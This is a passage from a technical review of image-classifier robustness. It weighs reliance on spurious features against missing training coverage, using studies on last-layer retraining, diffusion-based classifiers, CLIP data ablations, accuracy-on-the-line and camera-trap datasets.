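The balanced set in step 3 normally comes from held-out images and contains more of the rare combinations than the training set, so retraining might work by supplying missing data. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried taking the balanced set from the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| First stage | Images used to refit the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
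|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Same | Balanced held-out images | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Same | Balanced subset of the training images | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Same, but without minority images | Balanced subset of the training images | 89.9% | 89.0% |
| ERM from random initial weights | None | 6.9% | 39.8% |
| Same | Balanced subset of the training images | 45.4% | 83.4% |
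| Pretrained on ImageNet only | Balanced held-out images | 88.7% | 73.1% |

The best evidence against the missing-data explanation is the CelebA result from random initial weights. The network was trained without any outside images, yet refitting its last layer on some of its own training images raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 83.4%. The method did need sex labels for those images, and it used labelled held-out images to choose settings such as the penalty strength. These labels indicate which feature to trust, but they add almost no information about what blond hair looks like.

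Withholding the minority images from the first stage helped on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that a network's features for images it has already fitted differ from its features for new ones, so a last layer fitted to familiar minority images works less well on unfamiliar ones. The model reached 89.0% even though its feature extractor had never been trained on a blond man from CelebA, so the missing combination had not prevented the extractor from learning to recognize hair colour in men.

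Some earlier studies had found that retraining helped even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set, which suggested that retraining was useful in itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested one explanation, that the network's features collapse together on training images but not on held-out ones. They found no strong evidence of this collapse within the usual length of training. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images separately in the two stages. Retraining helped substantially only when the second stage was better balanced than the first, and did harm when it was less balanced.

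Hill and colleagues conclude that balance explains most of the benefit. But their experiment can't separate the effect of correlation from the effect of scarcity, because they kept the total number of images in each stage fixed. Raising the ratio from 0.05 to 1 therefore increases the minority's share from about 5% to 50%, which means the model also sees about ten times as many minority images.

Some methods do not need labels for the spurious feature. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, gives each held-out image a weight proportional to e^(−γp), adjusted for the size of its class, where p is the probability that a first network gave to the correct label and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Images with low p come disproportionately from minority groups, so the weights roughly balance the groups.

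### What pretraining contributes

The last row of the table is a reason for caution about Waterbirds results. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy with only its last layer trained on Waterbirds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), a larger network pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 94.0% without training its feature extractor on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. ImageNet-22k has separate classes for many of the same kinds of bird. High accuracy on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that its own training images were sufficient, and without pretraining they clearly weren't sufficient for this method.

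Results on CelebA depend less on pretraining, at least for an ordinary ResNet-50. ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%, compared with 88.3% after training on the faces. But Izmailov and colleagues also reached 88.3% with a much larger pretrained network that had not been trained on the faces, so pretraining on other images can replace much of what a model would learn from CelebA too.

They mainly asked whether methods designed to protect minority groups learn better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% for GroupDRO and 68.8% for ERM. After they refitted each network's last layer on balanced images, it was 90.0% for GroupDRO and 91.1% for ERM. They found similarly small differences on their other datasets, and the best GroupDRO networks gained nothing from refitting. GroupDRO apparently works mainly by giving better weights to features that ERM also learns.

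Architecture and pretraining mattered much more. On three of the four image datasets, networks with higher average accuracy before refitting also had higher worst-group accuracy after it. The exception was a set of chest X-rays. Refitting rarely helped on these, which suggests that the last layer was already weighting the features well.

### Doubts that the last layer is enough

Refitting the last layer can only reuse features that the network has already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit on digit-and-vehicle collages like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label on 95% or 99% of the training images, refitting recovered nearly all the accuracy available from the photographs. When the digit always matched, refitting reached about the same accuracy as it did on a network trained only on digits (61.4%), so there is no sign that the network had learned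 anything specific about cars and trucks.

*Freeze then Train* (2022) shows theoretically that, in a simplified two-layer network, ERM is guaranteed to learn features good enough for refitting only if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one. That condition may well not hold in medical images, where the signs of disease are often faint and a marker in the corner is easy to see.

A feature can also mix core and spurious information. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) replaced either the object or the digit in a collage with one from another image and measured how much the network's output changed. Replacing the object accounted for 69.9% of the total change after ERM, 81.6% after last-layer retraining, and 95.6% in a network trained without the correlation.

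Chew and Wang trace the problem to global average pooling, a step in which many convolutional networks average each feature over the whole image. Before this step, one feature may respond to the digit in the top half of the image and to the object in the bottom half. Pooling leaves only the average, so the last layer can't separate the two. They replaced the plain average with a weighted one that a small added module computes for each image, and trained only this module and the last layer on balanced images. The object's share of the change rose to 95.2%. The frozen layers had therefore kept information about the digit and the object separate, although this may be much harder when the core and spurious features occupy the same place, as an object's shape and texture do.

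*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests the method on skin photographs. In the training set, 46% of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones showed coloured patches stuck to the skin, so the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images for refitting and testing.

| Test images | ERM | Last layer refitted |
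|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy in the worst group rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But after refitting, the worst group is benign images without patches, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only to 77.7%. Activity maps also showed that the network still used some features that responded to patches.

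However, the patches don't seem to explain why ERM missed a third of the malignant cases. If the network had treated a patch as a sign of benign skin, pasting one onto a malignant image should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy was about the same with and without it. This test is limited because the network may have responded differently to pasted patches than to real ones. A simpler explanation for the missed cases is that benign training images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one. Refitting on a balanced set also corrects that imbalance, so the gain from refitting is weak evidence of bias-fitting.

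### Errors in the features and errors in the classifier

The training sets of Waterbirds and CelebA contain every combination of label and spurious feature found in their test sets, so these benchmarks test only a change in how common each combination is. Handling a new domain is harder. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on ordinary photographs and copies with altered textures, its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, rose only from 23.8% to 27.2%. Training the whole network on the same two kinds of image gave 27.6%, so the last layer was not the main obstacle.

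*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to locate such failures by splitting a network's error on a new domain into four parts. Measuring three of them requires fitting extra linear classifiers to the network's frozen features.

| Part of the error | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Underfitting | The network's error on the training domains |
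| Inseparability | The additional error, on the new domain, of the best linear classifier for that domain |
| Misalignment | The additional error when one linear classifier has to serve the training domains and the new one |
| Wrong classifier | The additional error of the last layer that the network actually learned |

Suppose a network has 2% error on its training domains and 30% on a new one. If the best classifier for the new domain alone has 10% error there, and the best shared classifier has 14%, the four parts are 2, 8, 4 and 16 points. The 16 points, more than half of the error, would come from the choice of last layer. A large inseparability term would instead mean that the features were inadequate.

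They applied this to a variant of Colored MNIST in which each training domain had its own colour for each of three digits. Colour therefore identified the digit perfectly within a domain, but the colours in a new domain were all different. Underfitting and inseparability were close to zero for ERM and most other methods. Total error usually exceeded 80%, and nearly all of it came from misalignment and the wrong classifier.

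This measurement doesn't establish that the networks had learned the digits' shapes and only needed a better last layer. Colour also identifies the digit perfectly within the new domain, so a linear classifier fitted there could use the new colours. More convincing evidence of bias-fitting is that one method solved the task with the same images. It added a penalty that makes the features statistically independent of the domain, and with a strong enough penalty the error was 9% on both the training domains and the new one. The training images were therefore sufficient, which makes this a clear case of bias-fitting in a new domain, even though unfamiliar colours are a diversity shift by the measures of Ye and colleagues.

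On Camelyon17, where the new domain is another hospital, inseparability was the largest part of the error for the networks that performed well. Inseparability varied a lot between training runs, however, and only two unseen hospitals were available. In the first few passes through the data, the wrong classifier was instead the largest part of the error at the test hospital. The features became less useful there as training continued.

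Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, froze its features and trained only a last layer on the Camelyon17 training hospitals. Error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained in full from random initial weights. ImageNet doesn't show lymph-node tissue, so pretraining gave the frozen network no direct coverage of the new hospital. But it did add over a million outside images, and the frozen network also had a different architecture. Either explanation could also account for poor features, because a network may learn them by concentrating on one hospital's staining or by having too few hospitals to learn from.

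### Modelling the image instead of the label

Last-layer retraining keeps the features that ERM learned, whereas a generative classifier learns different ones. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. A generative classifier estimates p(x|y), the probability of the image given the label, so it has to model the cow as well as the grass. It then chooses the label with the highest p(x|y)p(y), which by Bayes' theorem is also the label with the highest p(y|x).

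Li and colleagues used diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, the procedure adds random noise ε to an image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and the label. To classify a new image, they add noise to it many times, ask the network to predict the noise under each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest average error:

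$$\hat{y}=\arg\min_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\,\big\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\varepsilon\big\rVert^2$$

Here x_t is the image after t steps of added noise, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. Repeating this for every label makes classification very slow, and the researchers consider the amount of computation impractical at present.

They trained every model from random initial weights and chose settings using only images from the training distribution, so the comparison avoids two common sources of outside information. The table compares accuracy on the worst group for Waterbirds and CelebA, on all images for Camelyon17, and on the worst region for FMoW, a set of satellite images labelled by land use.

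| Dataset | What changes in the test | ERM | Best of three other methods | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Mix of known groups | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Mix of known groups | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | Later years and mix of regions | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

The Waterbirds result is the most impressive, since refitting the last layer of a network trained from scratch had reached only about 50%. The bird pictures evidently contained much more usable information than the network had learned through ERM. On CelebA, the generative classifier was barely better than an ordinary classifier trained with equal numbers of examples from each class. The diffusion model has about 15 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, so size alone is unlikely to explain the result.

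Reduced reliance on spurious features may explain only part of these gains. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifier was also much more accurate on images from the training distribution, and its accuracy after the shift was about what one would expect from an ordinary classifier equally accurate on those images. On CelebA, and possibly Camelyon17, it did better after the shift than its accuracy on the training distribution would predict.

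FMoW also complicates comparisons with last-layer retraining. Izmailov and colleagues reached 50.6% on it by retraining the last layer of a stronger, pretrained network, but their balanced set came from the same later years as the test images. Part of that result may therefore come from training on images from the new period.

### When the generative approach has an advantage

Li and colleagues compared logistic regression, which predicts the label directly, with linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian distribution. They used a simple setting with labels of +1 and −1. The core feature is the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The spurious feature has size B, and its sign matches the label's in 90% of the examples. The remaining features, about a thousand, are pure noise.

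With enough data, linear discriminant analysis gives each of these features a weight equal to the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. For the core feature, this is 2/σ². The spurious feature has class averages of 0.8B and −0.8B and a variance of 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B/0.36B², or about 4.4/B. Multiplying this weight by the feature's size, B, gives a contribution to the score of about 4.4, whatever the value of B. The generative classifier therefore doesn't rely more on the spurious feature when B is larger, whereas a maximum-margin classifier tends to.

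The outcome therefore depends on how consistent the core feature is. At σ = 0.15, it contributes about 89 to the score on average, far more than the spurious feature's 4.4. At σ = 0.6, it contributes only 5.6. When the spurious feature points the wrong way at this higher σ, the average margin is 1.1 with a standard deviation of 3.3, so the classifier gets about 37% of those examples wrong even with unlimited data.

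In the simulations at σ = 0.15, linear discriminant analysis gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. At σ = 0.6, logistic regression did better both before and after the shift. It also did better when the pure-noise features were weak, because it had little noise to overfit. Li and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. A generative classifier gives the most weight to whichever feature agrees with the label most consistently, which helps only if that is the core feature.

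### Several shortcuts at once

Real images may contain several spurious features, and reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another, making some errors worse. Li, Evtimov and colleagues reported this in *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023) and called it the Whac-a-Mole effect. (This Li is not the one who studied generative classifiers.) One of their datasets, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background and another object in the scene.

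*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how this can happen using a linear model, in which the core feature and each shortcut add to the score of the correct label or subtract from it. Suppose the core feature is worth 2, the background 3 and a watermark 1.5. If the background is misleading and the watermark is helpful, the total is 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the classifier is right. If researchers remove its reliance on the watermark, the total falls to −1 and the classifier is wrong. The background's influence is unchanged, but the watermark no longer offsets it.

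The worst case, in which both shortcuts are misleading, still improves, with the total rising from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy if the groups include every combination of misleading shortcuts, although accuracy can fall in particular groups. Some shortcuts can remain, as long as the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

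Alavi tested a remedy that edits the training images so that a shortcut becomes random. The test used a version of Waterbirds with a watermark that agreed with the label on 90% of the training images.

| Shortcuts made random | Only background misleading | Only watermark misleading | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
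| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Missing data could also explain part of this pattern. Before the edits, about 4.5% of the training images (5% × 90%) had a misleading background and a helpful watermark. Making the watermark random reduced that to 2.5%, so the group whose accuracy fell had also become rarer. The same edits raised the share of images with two misleading shortcuts from 0.5% to 2.5%.

Good edits are hard to produce automatically. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 20.0% with ERM, 94.1% with exact edits of both shortcuts and 72.0% with edits from a generative model. Many of the generated edits on these benchmarks failed to change the intended shortcut.

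Alavi also compared training the whole network on edited images with retraining only the last layer. On the watermarked birds, with an ImageNet-pretrained network, worst-group accuracy was 98.2% for the whole network and 95.7% for the last layer. On cat and dog photographs with four artificial shortcuts, with a network trained from random initial weights, it was 71.3% for the whole network and 19.0% for the last layer. The shortcuts had evidently kept that network from learning enough about the animals, although it could learn much better features from the same photographs once the shortcuts no longer predicted the label.

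## Evidence that missing coverage causes failures

Training a different learner on the same images can show that they contain information ERM did not use. Researchers can also keep the learner fixed and change which kinds of image it trains on. The strongest evidence for under-coverage comes from experiments of this second kind with CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021.

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network. OpenAI trained them on about 400 million captioned pictures to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption, and different lists for mismatched pairs. To classify a picture, a user writes a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a cow", and CLIP picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the picture's. CLIP can therefore classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels.

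CLIP recognizes drawings much better than its accuracy on photographs would suggest, an advantage researchers call effective robustness. ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50,000 drawings of ImageNet's classes. According to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), an ImageNet-trained classifier that gets 68% of ordinary photographs right should get about 14% of these drawings right. A version of CLIP with similar accuracy on photographs got 50%.

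Fang, Ilharco and colleagues found in 2022 that CLIP's effective robustness comes from the distribution of its training images, and hardly at all from their number, the captions or the loss function. Networks trained on the same images had similar effective robustness whatever the training method.

This finding does not show which property of the images matters. Web pictures include many drawings, which cover the target domain directly, but also very varied photographs, from which a network might learn to recognize objects in any style.

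### Removing the closest matches

The 2023 study tested whether CLIP succeeds because its training images closely resemble the test images. It used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. Removing duplicates left 199 million images (LAION-200M). About 3.1% of the test sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set.

The researchers measured how similar two pictures were by comparing their embeddings from an existing CLIP model. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that picture was. This left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They then added ImageNet's training pictures and trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the combined set.

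Removing 8.3 million close matches to the sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on them from 50.2% to 44.8%. Close matches therefore account for only about 5 of the 36 points by which CLIP exceeded the expected 14%. Accuracy on the sketches was still 44.1% after the close matches to six test sets, 12.4 million pictures in all, were removed at once.

The procedure removed particular pictures and not the whole domain, which weakens this result as evidence against under-coverage. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs from the training set but kept sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether CLIP could learn to recognize a sketched dog from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats.

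### Training on photographs alone

In the follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the drawings themselves. To find them among 199 million pictures, they first labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep the fine texture of things, as photographs and realistic computer graphics do. Renditions have flat or simplified texture, as in most sketches, paintings and clip art. Collages and pictures consisting mainly of text counted as ambiguous.

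They then trained several domain classifiers on 13,000 of these pictures and kept two, one for finding natural images and one for finding renditions. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the pictures it selected from a validation set were of the right type. At these strict thresholds, the classifiers missed more than half of the pictures they were meant to find. Two more people relabelled 3,000 test pictures, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

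The table gives the estimated make-up of three training sets. The lower figure in each range comes from the strict threshold and the higher one from the default threshold. The remaining pictures are ambiguous.

| Training set | Number of pictures | Natural | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 199.7 million | 28.4–60.7% | 7.9–13.9% |
| LAION without close matches (2023 study) | 187.5 million | 29.6–63.0% | 6.4–11.8% |
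| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 36.0–89.2% | 0.4–1.2% |

Even by the strict count, LAION-200M contains about 16 million renditions, while ImageNet has about 5,000. More than 11 million renditions remained after the earlier study removed close matches, which may well explain why accuracy fell so little.

The researchers used the strict classifiers to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong kind. In a sample of 1,000 pictures from a set of paintings, for example, 101 were natural images. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of 57 million pictures and tested them on five collections of natural images and seven of renditions.

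| Training set | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The effective robustness on drawings of the model trained on natural images was also much closer to that of ImageNet classifiers. Most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize to drawings therefore depended on having drawings in its training data.

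Training on more natural images did not close the accuracy gap on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. At every size, the model trained on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition test sets as a model trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. On natural test images, the ratio stayed at about 1 or above.

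The figures for natural images alone may be too favourable. If 2% of the 57 million pictures were in the wrong category, more than a million pictures that are not clearly natural would remain in the set. The researchers also did not control which objects appear in the natural images and which in the renditions, so removing the renditions may have made some objects rarer. The stable accuracy on natural images suggests that this was not the main reason for the loss.

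They also varied the share of renditions while keeping the total number of images fixed, to find the best mixture. The same range of ratios gave the best overall accuracy at every dataset size. The main text gives this range as one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption reverses it to one to three renditions per natural image.

Adding a small number of renditions, such as drawings, to a fixed set of natural images improved accuracy on renditions more than adding a much larger number of natural images. Natural images also helped, since models that started with more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

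### Missing sketches or misleading texture?

A model trained only on photographs may fail on sketches because its training data contained no examples of how lines and flat colours represent objects. It may also fail because it relies on texture, which most sketches lack, in which case the failure is at least partly due to bias-fitting.

Adding renditions to the training set would help under either explanation, because it covers the missing domain and also supplies pictures that a network cannot label by their texture. The two effects are especially hard to separate here because the researchers labelled pictures as renditions based on their simplified texture, so removing renditions also removed most of the pictures in which texture was a poor guide to the label.

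The results at different scales don't settle the question either. A set of 57 million photographs has no more sketches than a set of 4 million, and texture presumably predicts the label about equally well in both. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention reliance on texture as a possible cause of the gap, and conclude that adding natural images is not enough to remove all such effects.

A better test would weaken the link between texture and label without adding any drawings to the training data. Researchers could edit photographs to swap surfaces between objects of different classes, giving a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. In a control set, they would swap surfaces only between objects of the same class, so texture would still predict the label. They would then train a network on each set and test both on sketches. If the network trained with mixed-up textures did much better than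 the control network, reliance on texture would be a major cause of the failure. If both did equally badly, missing sketches would be the more likely cause. The edited pictures would have to keep their photographic detail, because pictures that looked painted would supply some of the missing coverage.

An easier test could reuse the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues have already trained. Smoothing away the texture in photographs, as Burgert and colleagues did, would measure how much each model depends on it. If the model trained with renditions depended on texture just as much as the model trained without them, this would favour the coverage explanation, because the renditions would have taught the model to handle drawings without reducing its general reliance on texture. There is already a weak hint of this in Gavrikov and Keuper's network trained with extra photographs, which generalized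 better without preferring shape any more strongly.

### Why accuracy rises in both domains

Models that are more accurate on a familiar domain are usually more accurate on a new one too. This is another argument against bias-fitting, because models that owed their higher accuracy to spurious features should do worse in a new domain. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on new domains against its accuracy on familiar ones. On a suitable scale, the points fell close to a straight line for many datasets.

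| Training domain | New domain | Models | Fit to a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam), pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam), models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

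R² is 1 when all the points lie exactly on the line. On CIFAR-10, changing the model size, training length or number of training images moved a model along the line but not off it. Camelyon17 was an exception, with models that had 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scoring between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at the new one.

Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on normally distributed data, and a simplified version shows the idea. Suppose a model's margins in the familiar domain follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1. Its accuracy is then Φ(m), where Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below m. If the new domain weakens every feature by the same factor a and leaves the noise unchanged, accuracy there is Φ(am), so

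$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{familiar}})$$

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies makes this relationship a straight line. With a = 0.5, a model with 84.1% accuracy in the familiar domain has 69.1% in the new one, and a model with 97.7% has 84.1%. Every model does worse in the new domain, but the better model stays ahead.

Some researchers take the pattern as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. In a large 2022 study, Wenzel and colleagues reported finding no case in which more accurate models did worse in the new domain because they had overfitted to spurious features.

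However, accuracy can rise in both domains even if every model relies on the background. Let c and b be the contributions of the core feature and the background to the average margin, and suppose the background is misleading throughout the new domain. Accuracy is then Φ(c + b) in the familiar domain and Φ(c − b) in the new one.

| Core feature (c) | Background (b) | Familiar domain | New domain |
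|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 99.4% | 69.1% |

The models in the top three rows rely equally on the background and differ only in how well they use the core feature. Those that use it better are more accurate in both domains, even though the background causes all of the accuracy loss in the new domain. The models with c = 1.5 differ only in their use of the background, and those with higher accuracy in the familiar domain have lower accuracy in the new one. The relationship between accuracy in the two domains therefore depends on how the models differ from each other, not on why they all lose accuracy.

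### When better models do worse

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed trade-offs between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy because their models were too similar. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17, froze the features and retrained the last layer many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy at the hospitals seen in training and lowered it at the new one.

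The trade-off became obvious when they added a penalty that made jointly trained last layers rely on different features. Differences between the networks hid it when they put all ten networks in one plot and kept only the last layers trained for ten passes. They also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, which has a spurious correlation built in, so that result is weak evidence of how common such patterns are in natural data.

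An inverse pattern does not prove bias-fitting. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce one. On Camelyon17, nobody has identified the features that help at the old hospitals and hurt at the new one.

Another reply is that the usual benchmarks do not test for spurious correlations. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that the later satellite images in FMoW do not reverse any correlation from the training years. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features. They show that under those conditions, models with higher accuracy in the training domain no longer tend to have higher accuracy in the new one. In most of the leading datasets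 they examined, accuracy in the two domains still rises together.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, but a benchmark from another hospital won't expose the problem if most patients there with a collapsed lung have tubes too.

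This reply leaves open that bias-fitting is a danger in general, but it weakens the case that bias-fitting explains failures on the benchmarks themselves. If a dataset contains no harmful change in a spurious correlation, something else must make classifiers lose accuracy on it, and missing coverage is an obvious candidate.

Averages over a whole test set may also hide the harm. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test images each one classified correctly. They searched for groups of test images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

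| Dataset (new domain) | Test images | Largest group with a clear inverse pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (another hospital system) | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Camelyon17 (one of two new hospitals) | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Terra Incognita (new camera) | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was 0.86 over all test images but −0.60 over the selected 55,000. The correlation stayed positive in randomly chosen groups. It was near 0 among the images misclassified most often, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation. The negative correlation also did not appear among the images least similar to the training images, as measured by CLIP. This is some evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause, although CLIP may represent similarity differently from the classifiers.

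The PACS result fits the coverage explanation better. The models were trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, and only about 6% of the sketches showed a clear inverse pattern. This agrees with the LAION experiments, in which adding renditions helped a lot, but it doesn't rule out that all the models relied on texture.

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text as CLIP does, behaved differently when Salaudeen and colleagues tested them without further training. Models that did better on the familiar domains also did better on the selected images, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. This makes labelling errors a less likely explanation, because if the selected images merely had wrong labels, better vision-language models should also have done worse on them. The result does not show that these models avoid spurious features, because the researchers had not trained them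 on the domains of either group of images, and both groups may have been in the models' web training data.

### The camera-trap case

Researchers often cite camera-trap pictures as an example of classifiers relying on the background. Each camera's scenery is fixed, and Beery and colleagues report that each location has its own mix of species, so a classifier can learn to treat the rocks and bushes at one location as a sign of "bobcat". That link remains even if the overall mix of species is similar across the training and test locations.

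The same pictures give plenty of reason to suspect missing coverage. Animals may be tiny, blurred, partly hidden by a bush or so close that only part of the body is visible, and the cameras differ in their flash and night vision. In one failure, the classifier labeled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84. The image had been cropped to the animal, so most of the scenery could not have misled the classifier.

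In a test on cropped images, Beery and colleagues also varied the number used for training. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. More images from the same cameras evidently help little. But both explanations predict this, because the extra images don't show the new locations and they leave the link between species and background intact.

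Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference. This result is harder to interpret, because adding locations should both improve coverage and make any one background less useful as a clue. Ten locations may be too few for either effect. Beery and colleagues expect the gap to narrow with many more.

Their detection experiments, in which a network draws a box around any animal without naming the species, count against the simplest version of the coverage explanation. The detection score on single frames fell only from about 77% at known places to about 70% at new ones, and it hardly fell when the network could use a whole burst of frames. Unfamiliar scenery therefore did not stop the network from finding the animals. But naming the species requires finer distinctions, and may require views of the animal that the training set lacks.

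The search by Salaudeen and colleagues gives the best evidence of bias-fitting in these pictures. Over all the images from a new camera, the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar cameras and their accuracy on the new one was 0.89. For a selected 1,000 images, about 16% of the total, it was −0.77. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those left out included bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. Hidden animals and infrared light are also gaps in coverage, but a gap alone would not naturally make models that did better on familiar cameras do worse on the selected images. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to rely on spurious features such as daylight.

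Regions that are far apart differ in even more ways at once. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) attribute the loss of accuracy in new regions to both new backgrounds and species that were absent from training. To address both, they use a general detector to find the animals, then train a classifier on a small number of labelled pictures from the new region. *WildIng* (2026), a model designed for geographical shifts, is tested on pictures from the African savanna and the deserts and woodlands of the American Southwest. A drop in accuracy between two such regions could have many causes.

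An experiment like Zech and colleagues' with pneumonia rates could distinguish bias-fitting from missing coverage for cameras within one region. Researchers would build two training sets with the same cameras, the same number of pictures and the same overall number of each species. In one set, every camera would have the same mix of species, and in the other, each camera would keep its own mix. If training on the first set gave higher accuracy at new places, that would be evidence of bias-fitting, since both sets would cover the same places equally well. A simpler check uses the empty frames that cameras often take when wind triggers them. If a classifier trained only on animal pictures labels a camera's empty frames with the species most common at that camera, it must be using the background.
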